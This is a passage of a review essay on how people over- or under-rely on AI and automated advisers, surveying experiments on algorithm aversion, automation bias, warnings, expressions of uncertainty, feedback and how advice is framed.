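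Switching to the AI's answer is much harder to defend here than in the drone task, where participants could argue that the robot might well have a better memory than they did. In the third experiment, the AI classified 75% of the samples correctly and people working alone were far more accurate, so by the calculation above they should have kept their own answers when the two conflicted. The instructions also defined what counted as a correct answer, so participants could judge each sample without relying on the AI.

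Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had used it reported noticing errors, and in the third, 80.7% of all participants did. We can't tell much from the 58% figure about whether noticing helped, because the people who saw the errors and the people who copied them could have been largely different people. In the third experiment, too many people noticed errors for that to be possible. Even if everyone who noticed nothing had got every problem sample wrong, the people who noticed errors must still have got about 22% wrong with its help, three times the error rate of people who worked alone before they had seen the AI.

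Vicente and Matute asked about the errors after the task, so some people may have noticed them only towards the end. But in the groups that started with the AI, people made more mistakes as the assisted phase went on, whereas gradually noticing the errors should have led them to make fewer. The researchers suggest fatigue, habit or growing trust as reasons. Growing trust fits the first two experiments, where people who made more mistakes also rated the AI as more accurate. In the third, where most people noticed errors, those ratings no longer predicted how often people repeated the AI's mistakes.

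Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People who have got used to reading labels may need time to start examining samples carefully again, or they may have learned an incorrect rule from the AI. The third experiment supports the second explanation, because participants had 40 samples in which to readjust and still made nearly as many mistakes. Their answers to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct classification, also support it. People who had already worked with the AI put 74% of these samples in the category that matched its bias, while those who had not yet seen it put 53% there.

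If people do learn a wrong rule in this way, a warning given after they have used a system may come too late, because they can accept that the AI was often wrong without realising which of their own habits came from it. The stakes were low, however, since there was no disease and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Clinicians also have years of training in diagnosis, whereas these participants had learned their rule from a dozen practice samples. In 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested 175 students on the same task and reported that telling some of them the AI's error rate reduced the bias they acquired.

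## Laboratory decision aids whose errors people see or are told

People who labelled tissue samples copied an AI's mistakes even after noticing them. In other laboratory studies, however, when people watched a decision aid work before choosing whether to rely on it, its errors reduced both their trust and their reliance. Sometimes they abandoned an aid that performed better than they did.

### An aid that looked for hidden soldiers

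Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students at Cameron University used an automated aid to help them decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

However, explaining why the aid might make mistakes made students trust and rely on it more, even when the extra trust was unwarranted. In the virtual office, a robot's unsupported claim about the closest exit had much the same effect.

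An explanation of an aid's errors can justify relying on it more, but only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. Suppose an aid is wrong in 20% of pictures, half the pictures are shadowed, and all the errors occur in those. The aid is then always right in clear pictures and right in 60% of shadowed ones. Someone who is right 70% of the time in both kinds should follow the aid in clear pictures and their own judgement in shadowed ones, which would make them right 85% of the time overall. If the explanation doesn't help them recognise the cases where the aid is unreliable, the aid is still right 80% of the time and they have no new reason to trust it. If they trust it more anyway, the explanation may only have made the errors seem excusable.

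### Betting on a forecast

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used real former students' application data to predict each student's percentile in the class on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and later career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

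The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One watched the model make 15 forecasts, one made 15 forecasts themselves, one did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone except the control group saw the true percentile after each forecast. Before a further round of ten students, all participants had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for the whole round. They earned $1 for each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

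People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, although it was the better choice in every group. Seeing their own results did not make people significantly less likely to choose themselves.

Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, used an easier task, ranking US states by their number of departing air passengers. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger from the first study. The table shows how much smaller the share choosing the model was among people who had seen both forecasters than among those who had not seen the model. These differences are estimated from the reported test statistics, assuming that 30% to 70% of people chose the model overall.

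| Study | Rival to the model | Rival's extra error | Fall in choosing the model | Fall among those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 15% | 40 points | 32 points |
| 3a | Oneself | 97% | 13 points | 10 points |
| 3b | Oneself | 90% | 15 points | 12 points |
| 4 | A stranger | 15% | 23 points | 16 points |

The last column is the most striking, because these people had watched the model make smaller errors on average and still turned away from it, though the fall in that column was not statistically significant in Study 3a. The effect was also much smaller in the two studies where the model made about half as much error as the participants. This suggests that people gave the model some credit for its accuracy, but those studies also differed in other ways, including the task and the number of forecasts.

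Pride does not fully explain the reluctance to bet on the model, since people in Study 4 were reluctant even though they had no forecasts of their own to defend. But they were more willing to bet on the model than people in Study 1, which suggests that pride, or the fun of betting on oneself, explains some of the reluctance.

### Losing faith in the model but not in oneself

In the first study, people saw the model make a long series of errors. Its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average. Guessing 50 for every student would have given an average error of 25 if the students' true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Participants had good reason to think less of the model, but even more reason to doubt their own forecasts, which were off by nearly 27 percentiles on average.

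After the task, participants estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth, and their estimates show where they went wrong. The true rates can be calculated from the average bonuses.

| Estimated share of close forecasts | Saw neither | Saw the model | Saw own results | Saw both | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 47% | 28% | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| Oneself | 37% | 33% | 27% | 32% | 14% |

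People who saw the model's errors formed more accurate beliefs about it, so in this sense their trust became better calibrated. But those who saw only the model's results had nothing to correct their opinion of themselves. On average they came to believe, wrongly, that they forecast better than the model, and given that belief it was reasonable to bet on themselves. In the terms of the first section, their estimate of r had fallen towards its real value, while their estimate of q remained far too high.

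This can't explain the choices of people who saw both sets of results. On average, they still thought the model was somewhat more accurate, but most bet on their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human. The model apparently had to seem clearly better before people would choose it.

In Study 3b, many participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to give a perfect answer still did not bet on it. Among participants with this belief, 63% of those who had not seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing errors reduced use of the model, but more than a third of those who had not seen any also avoided it.

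Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Their confidence ratings mostly support this. Confidence in the model fell in all four studies that varied what people saw, whereas confidence in the human fell significantly only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. But in Study 3b, people's expectations of the model and of themselves both fell by about half. People who had seen nothing expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. After watching the model, people expected 15 from it, and after seeing their own results they expected about 8 from themselves. (The true numbers were 6 and 2.) So whether people seem to judge machines more harshly depends partly on how one measures the loss of confidence.

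The design also has no group that watched the model perform without erring. The researchers treat seeing the model perform and seeing it err as the same thing. That is fair for forecasts of this kind, but it means they can't say how many errors it takes to lower people's trust in the model, or how large the errors must be.

### Stated accuracy and accuracy that people observe

Dietvorst's participants had to judge the model for themselves from a series of individual results. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin and colleagues instead gave people a figure for the model's accuracy, and later a second figure to compare it with.

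In the first of its three experiments, 1,994 people recruited online made predictions about 40 real speed-dating events. For each event, they read about a participant and their date, predicted whether the participant would want to meet the date again, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their own. Some people learned nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 events, a screen showed people how often they and the model had each been right. The model's accuracy was always 80%.

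Before the feedback, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was right 90% or 95% of the time. Those who had read 60% or 70% followed it about as often as those given no figure. A possible reason is that people already assume a model is mediocre when they are told nothing about its accuracy.

The feedback made the model's stated accuracy matter less. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback, and 1.4% afterwards. For the trust that people reported, the share fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference before or after the feedback, though Yin and colleagues caution that much larger stakes might.

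In the second experiment, 757 people were told that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, then saw it be right either every time or only 55% of the time. The stated figure affected how often people followed the model after a perfect run, but had no significant effect after the poor one. Ignoring the stated figure was sensible then, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 correct less than once in 10,000 runs.

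To measure the effect of observed accuracy, Yin and colleagues then had 1,042 people do a task in two halves. The model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time in the first half, and everyone saw the same predictions in the second. People who had seen the model do badly followed it significantly less in the second half, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy still mattered, even after the poor run. They think this result differs from that of their second experiment because the two stated accuracies were further apart.

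Later work by Rechkemmer and Yin suggests that telling people a model's accuracy can affect their reported trust more than their use of the model. In their analysis, stated accuracy explained 3.5% of the variation in reported trust but less than 1% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer. The difference may not be general, because in the speed-dating experiment stated accuracy initially had a slightly larger effect on switching than on reported trust.

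These results don't look much like algorithm aversion. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that people seemed to compare the model's score with their own. They trusted the model more after the feedback if it had outscored them, even though a score of 80% meant it had been wrong four times in 20. But when a model did far worse than its stated accuracy, even people it had outscored trusted it less. People may forgive errors more readily when the stated accuracy has led them to expect those errors.

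### Robots and the question of how general the effect is

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled earlier research to find out what influences trust in robots. They grouped the influences into robot, human and environmental factors. They then divided the robot factors into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality and proximity.

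The experimental results use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The correlational results use *r*, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Influence | Experiments (*d*) | Studies | Correlations (*r*) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.71 | 2 | 0.34 | 5 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.47 | 8 | 0.03 | 5 |
| Environment | 0.47 | 5 | 0.11 | 4 |
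| Person | −0.02 | 2 | 0.09 | 7 |

Performance was the strongest influence on trust by both methods. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.71 means that the average person with a well-performing robot trusts it more than about 76% of people with a poorly performing robot trust theirs. This effect is large, but the estimate comes from only two studies with 554 people in total. Results from the five correlational studies varied far more than chance would explain, so their average of 0.34 may not describe any particular situation well.

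The analysis also left out decision aids such as the soldier detector, and nearly all its studies measured trust by asking people once, after an interaction. It is therefore good evidence that people notice how well a robot performs and say so, but it provides little evidence about whether they then stop following the robot. In the Hertfordshire house, people rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but complied anyway.

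Hancock and colleagues mention an armed robot called SWORD, which the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because they distrusted it after malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. This was not necessarily too little reliance, because the loss from wrongly following an armed machine (F in the first section's formula) is so large that even rare malfunctions can justify not using it.

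Much of the dispute about whether people are averse to algorithms comes from using one name for several behaviours. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that readers often cite Dietvorst's work as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to a prediction if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement.

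The target-identification survey by Kahn and colleagues is a recent example of the broader usage, counting every rejection of correct algorithmic advice as aversion. The general public rejected 45.1% of correct advice and the West Point cadets 44.4%. But someone can reject correct advice because they misread the picture, without being averse to algorithms. The researchers describe their measure as narrow and suggest letting people explicitly override recommendations in future.

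People can also underuse human advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Participants relied too little on both. Someone who ignores a machine's good advice may therefore just be overconfident, and only a comparison with a human adviser can show whether they discount the advice more because it comes from a machine.

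### What made errors count

The forecasting studies and the smoke-filled corridor experiment put people in very different positions, which may be why their results seem to contradict each other. The table also includes the speed-dating and drone experiments, which fall between the two.

| | Student forecasts | Speed dating | Drone task | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of errors | The true answer after each of 15 forecasts | A score after 20 predictions | A general warning | One detour |
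| Evidence about oneself | The same, for some groups | A score | None | None |
| Moment of choice | Once, before ten forecasts | After each prediction | After each opinion | Once, during the alarm |
| Alternative | Own or a stranger's forecast | Own first answer | Own first answer | An exit that many missed |

Feedback is the clearest difference between the tasks. In the drone task, people could not discover that the robot was guessing, and they switched to its answer in most disagreements. In the forecasting and speed-dating tasks, the researchers told people the truth, and reliance changed accordingly. The form of the feedback probably also matters. A score shows people the model's accuracy next to their own, whereas people who see 15 separate results have to keep a tally and may mostly remember the worst misses. This could explain why people who saw both sets of results avoided the better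 forecaster in one task and trusted it more in the other, though nobody has tested the two forms of feedback on the same task.

It is less clear whether an obvious mistake reduces trust more than an excusable one. According to the review of earlier work in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, a 2025 study of dishonesty, people lose trust in algorithms quickly after an error, whatever its context or severity. The online maze experiments likewise found no difference between a slow robot and one that never reached the exit. But in the corridor experiment, people refused to follow the robot only after the more serious failures.

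The difficulty of a task can also affect reliance by changing how confident people are in themselves. In Dietvorst's second study, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and some earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to be within five. Those with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were more confident in themselves than the others were, but no less confident in the model. People who find a task easy have more reason to do it without help, and an adviser who fails at it will look worse by comparison.

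Participants in the forecasting studies also had an obvious alternative to the model, because the researchers asked them to choose between two named options. Rejecting the model took no extra effort, since they had to make their own forecasts whichever option they picked. By contrast, someone in a smoky corridor who rejects the robot still has to find another way out.

The last difference in the table is when people chose. Dietvorst's participants chose in advance, when they could compare only their general opinions of each forecaster. People in the speed-dating and drone tasks chose with a particular recommendation in front of them, so they could defer to the adviser whenever they felt unsure, without deciding that it was better than they were. But people can reject a faulty system without choosing in advance, as most did in the virtual office.

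### What it costs to leave a better system

Suppose a system is wrong in 20% of cases and a person working alone is wrong in 30%. If the person stops using the system after watching it make a few mistakes, they make 30 mistakes over 100 decisions instead of 20.

If the two make their mistakes independently, the 100 cases divide as follows:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
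| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The 14 cases in the upper right encourage people to stop using the aid, because in each one the person can see that they knew better than the machine. People who stop using it get the 24 cases in the lower left wrong, and without feedback they never learn which cases those were.

The person and the system disagree in 38 cases, and the system is right in 24 of them, or 63%. To do better than the system alone, the person therefore has to pick the right side in more than 63% of disagreements. Someone who always picked the right side would be right in 94 cases out of 100, so knowing when to overrule the system could help a lot. Choosing at random would give 75, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the system.

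People need many decisions to learn whether they or the system is better. Over 15 decisions with full feedback, about one person in five would beat this system by chance, and another one in seven would tie with it. After 100 decisions, about 4% would still be ahead. Of the people who saw both forecasters in Dietvorst's five studies, only the 17% who did not see the model do better had any excuse for choosing themselves.

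The money at stake in those studies was small. In the first, the model would have earned people an average of $1.78, while their own forecasts earned $1.38, so choosing their own forecasts cost them an average of 40 cents. Some may have accepted that loss because they preferred to make the forecasts themselves. The losses would be much larger for a hospital or lender that made the same choice over thousands of cases.

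The same three researchers found a partial remedy in a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. In the example above, if a person's adjustments spoil three of the system's 80 correct answers and fix none of its mistakes, that person is still right in 77 cases, seven more than they would get alone.

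## Experiments with warnings, uncertainty statements and forced checking

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts encourages them to use it, but designers who worry about faulty AI usually want people to rely on it less or check it first. To test whether a measure achieves this, researchers have to compare people who get the measure with people who don't. Neither the drone experiments nor the trial of AI-trained physicians included this comparison.

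### Why one figure is not enough

After a warning, how often people still follow correct advice matters as much as how often they follow wrong advice, because someone who ignores all advice never follows wrong advice either. In the invented example below, people have chosen between two answers, and an AI then recommends the one they didn't choose.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers right if 50% of advice is right | Final answers right if 80% of advice is right |
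|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Blanket warning | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Selective warning | 75% | 40% | 67.5% | 72% |

The blanket warning lowers both rates by 20 points. If half of the advice is right, people lose as many right answers as they gain, and if 80% is right, they end up worse off. The selective warning costs only five points on right advice, but even that only breaks even when 80% of the advice is right. In general, if a share *p* of the advice is right, and a measure lowers the following of right advice by *a* points and of wrong advice by *b* points, people give more right answers only when

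(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *a*.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) calculates both rates and divides the first by the second. This ratio can make an intervention look effective when it only makes people sceptical. In the example, the blanket warning raises the ratio from 1.33 to 1.5 without helping anybody, so it is safer to look at the two rates separately.

### General warnings

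*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a notice reading "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The study gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported the other. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

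The title is more definite than the data justify. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the notice could be from about 8% to 32%. The students also followed so little of the advice that a warning could not have reduced their reliance much. And Kıyak and colleagues designed every case to fit both diagnoses, so the experiment could not test whether the notice protects people from wrong advice. They did find a hint that the notice made students think. Of those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

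A different notice worked better in an experiment by Bo and colleagues. They recruited 400 people online to answer two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about the user's situation.

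On the LSAT questions, where half of the advice was wrong, people who saw this reminder followed wrong advice less and right advice more than people who saw the advice alone. In the jar task, people who saw the reminder moved less towards the AI's estimates but were no better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

The LSAT result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It comes from two questions, and it was the only clear improvement among three measures tried on two tasks. With six independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four. The reminder also did not significantly change how many questions people finally got right. Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed notice to wear off as users learn to ignore it.

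Warnings can also lower people's trust in AI without reducing its influence on them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment that discredited AI as a source before people read its misinformation. Their general trust in AI fell, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning just as much. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, suggests that a notice of possible inaccuracy might even backfire, because users may take it as a sign of honesty.

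### Doubt about a particular answer

Unlike a general notice that is the same under every answer, an expression of doubt can help people see which answers to check. In an experiment in September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, 290 of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that got four of the eight right. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but"). The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

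| Wording and type of answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt expressed | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, doubt expressed | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, no doubt expressed | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, doubt expressed | 83% | 52% |

Both wordings reduced agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones. By the formula above, first-person doubt increases accuracy if fewer than about 74% of the doubtful answers are right, and impersonal doubt does so if fewer than about 57% are. These limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis.

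The researchers had added the expressions of doubt at random, so doubtful answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The doubt seems to have helped people by prompting them to check. Those in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. A system that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should help more.

Ratings of the system's trustworthiness barely differed between the groups, so here behaviour changed without a matching change in that belief. The AI was wrong half the time. People got 64% of questions right with the plain AI and 73% when it expressed doubt in the first person. Those without AI got 74%, so both groups that used it would have done at least as well by ignoring the system.

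A preliminary experiment with cited sources also suggests that an AI's expressions of doubt work by prompting people to check its answers. When the AI expressed doubt, people checked its citations more often and then accepted fewer answers that the citations did not support. Their acceptance of supported answers changed little.

Coloured marks can direct attention more precisely than a written warning if they are in the right place. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an AI search tool greatly understated the cargo space of a large SUV. People were unlikely to question the figure when it was unmarked, but were more likely to ask a follow-up question when its colour marked it as uncertain. Accuracy on routine questions was about the same with and without colours.

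Other marks have had less useful effects. Many highlight tokens (words or word fragments) to which the language model gave a low probability. But these probabilities are an unreliable guide to truth, because a model can give a low probability to the wording of a true statement and a high probability to the wording of a false one. Bo and colleagues found that such highlighting helped people resist wrong advice on the LSAT but made them less likely to adopt good estimates outright in the jar task. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marks on tokens increased agreement with the AI overall. Marks on the relationships that an answer asserted led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

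### Having to think before accepting advice

An interface can make it hard to accept an AI's advice without checking it, rather than just telling people to check. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first. With AI, the simplest version is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice.

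*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people explanations of the AI's recommendations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and people's trust and preferences did not match their performance. Part of the reduction may come from using explanations as the comparison. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that an explanation can increase reliance whether or not the advice is right, so people who see explanations may rely on AI more than people who see only its answers. A reduction in overreliance also doesn't show whether people still follow the AI when it is right.

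Bo and colleagues showed one group an argument or calculation that stopped short of the answer, so participants had to work out what the AI was recommending. This group resisted more wrong advice in both the LSAT and jar tasks, but took significantly longer. They also tended to follow less right advice on the LSAT, although that drop could be due to chance. In the jar task, they were significantly less likely to adjust at all towards a good estimate. Some may have decided that working out the advice was not worth the effort.

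These results don't isolate the effect of deciding first, because everyone in that experiment did so. The researchers chose this design partly because they expected people who saw the advice immediately to engage less and rely on it too much. Participants still made mistakes after deciding first. They got 36% of the LSAT questions right alone and 46% with advice, but would have got 62% right if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either their own answer or the advice was correct.

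Committing to an answer first also does not determine how much people defer. The students in the drone task and the medical students who saw the ChatGPT notice all did this, but the drone-task students usually deferred when their adviser disagreed, while the medical students rarely did.

### Practice with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) directly compared two of the kinds of awareness described in the first section. Its 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail.

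Experiencing a failure worked better than the general warning, but only against that kind of failure. Participants who had seen the alarm fail to sound monitored the process more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. However, they checked the system's diagnoses no more than the others did, and made about as many errors of commission by acting on wrong diagnoses. This fits well with Lee and See's idea of functional specificity, since these participants had learned that the alarm was unreliable but had no bad experience of the diagnoses. The experiment had so few participants, though, that it could easily have missed a moderate effect on errors of commission.

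Evaluating an alarm also requires a second figure, the time an operator spends checking a process that is running normally. This is the equivalent of rejecting correct advice, and it matters when the operator has other work to do.

Failures during practice may also make people trust an aid too little. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more than experience of the aid working properly did. This is useful if people trust the aid too much to begin with, but the students who watched an aid miss camouflaged soldiers ended up distrusting it even when it was reliable.

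Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The 2008 experiment suggests that training can at least reduce errors of omission, which is compatible with the review's conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

### Payment and feedback

People might copy an AI's wrong answers because they have little reason to make an effort. In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people solved versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting but wrong answer. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They report a difference of 0.81 between people with accurate AI and people with faulty AI on Cohen's *h*, a scale for comparing proportions. The gap between 30%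 and 70% is about that size.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid for each correct answer and gave feedback. This changed people's overall performance, but faulty AI still made them less accurate. People also gained more from the incentives when they had help from accurate AI. Because the experiment combined payment and feedback, their separate effects are unclear. In the speed-dating experiment, a bonus of 10 cents had made no significant difference by itself.

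Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, isolated the effect of feedback. They had psychology students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. All the students had read that their adviser might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the model argued only for right answers with some students and only for wrong ones with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

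In the third of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of 420 students would learn the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one that each student had most confidently got right, so the advice was always wrong. Some students saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
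|---|---|---|
| Conversation with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the students more careful, because they could not tell that the answers were wrong. This also limits what people can learn from practice. With feedback, students were much less likely to follow an adviser with a bad record but much more likely to follow one with a good record. Averaged over both kinds of adviser, about 44% of students followed the wrong advice with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback did not make them better at noticing a trusted adviser's first mistake.

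The first experiment shows this more directly because the last piece of advice was right for some students and wrong for others. The students had received feedback throughout, and the last question was one they were unsure about. They followed the advice 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. So they had learned something about the adviser's general reliability, but could not tell which answers were wrong.

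Students' own knowledge seems to have helped them more in telling right advice from wrong. In the first two experiments, the first question they discussed was one they had answered with high confidence. They gave way to right advice 84% of the time and to wrong advice 57% of the time, before they had any record to judge the adviser by. This exploratory finding suggests that people are best at detecting wrong advice on the questions where they least need advice.

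In the second experiment, which had no feedback, students thought the consistently wrong adviser made errors more often than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they followed the two about equally often on the last question (89% and 90%). Students had some awareness of the fault, but it was too weak or too vague to affect what they did.

### Describing instead of instructing

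Across the table above, 42% of the students gave up a right answer after a conversation with the adviser, compared with 17% after a hint, in which the adviser stated its answer without arguing for it. Because the advice was always wrong, this doesn't show how much good advice people would reject if they got only a hint. But it suggests that the form of advice can matter as much as a warning about it.

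Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, changed the form in another way. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

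Some participants decided alone, and the rest received output from a language model. Some of the rest received output from a model that the researchers had biased to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The output was either an instruction (the model thinks you should call for police help) or a description (the model has flagged this call for risk of violence). The table shows how much a suggestion of police help multiplied the odds that participants called the police.

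| Participants and model | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no influence. A clinician who would otherwise call the police half the time would do so about 74% of the time after an instruction from the biased model, and 47% after a description. Neither clinicians nor non-experts showed significant bias when deciding alone. Both groups became more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men when the biased model gave instructions, but not when it gave descriptions.

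Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptions leave people enough freedom to correct the model's mistakes. The table supports a less favorable interpretation for non-experts, because descriptions from the unbiased model didn't significantly influence them either. They may have ignored the flags, which is also the effect of the blanket warning in the invented example.

Clinicians do seem to have followed the unbiased flags and not the biased ones, but the difference between their odds ratios for the two kinds of flag is only borderline significant (p is about 0.05, calculated from the published intervals). The researchers suggest that clinicians may have noticed that the biased model recommended police help unreasonably often.

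The experiment also doesn't give the two rates exactly, because Adam and colleagues measured disparities between groups of callers, not whether each decision was right, and an unbiased model can still be wrong about a particular call. The two forms of output also differed in more than their wording. Where one version gave an instruction to send medical help, the descriptive version showed no flag, and people may overlook a missing flag more easily than a sentence.

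### When there is no time to check

Participants in the hotline study only read about other people's emergencies on a screen. Most of the measures that helped in other studies also needed time. Answers that expressed doubt led people to search the web, and hiding the answers made them take longer. For feedback to help, someone has to tell people the right answer before their next decision, but a person in a smoky corridor finds out whether the robot was right only after following it.

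Shaw and Nave put people under time pressure in their second experiment. Accurate AI made up for some of the accuracy people lost under pressure, and faulty AI made people less accurate whether or not they were under pressure. But Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback in a separate experiment, so it is unclear whether either would help someone in a hurry.

Practice is more promising because it can take place before an emergency. But if the 2008 results carry over, a drill would have to include the kind of failure people need to catch. People who had seen a robot break down might learn to watch for breakdowns and still follow a robot that led them the wrong way without hesitating.

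Changing the wording of a message also adds little delay. A robot could display "smoke at the front entrance" instead of pointing to the back exit, and let people work out which way to go. But a description is not necessarily safer than an instruction. In the virtual office, the description "This exit is closer" persuaded people to follow a robot that had just led them astray.

A test of any of these measures would need some robots that were right and some that were wrong. If a guide robot is right 95% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, then by the formula above a measure has to reduce how often people follow bad directions by at least 19 percentage points for each point it reduces how often they follow good ones. Reliably detecting even a drop from 95% to 90% in following a good robot would take more than 400 people in each group, but the larger of the staged evacuations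 from Wagner's laboratory had 112 people altogether.

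## Drivers, lawyers and chatbot users outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can control what participants know about a fault and compare groups who know different things. Outside the laboratory, we have no such controlled comparison and must infer what drivers, lawyers and office workers knew from vehicle logs, court papers and surveys. But these people often had something real to lose, unlike the participants in staged evacuations and imaginary holidays.

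### Crashes with Autopilot switched on

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. It is a Level 2 system, which means the driver has to supervise it constantly. According to Tesla, its cars display a reminder of this whenever the driver switches Autopilot on, so users have received at least a general warning.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excludes 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, Autopilot was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear. The table shows the three largest groups of remaining crashes, with the mistakes drivers may have made.

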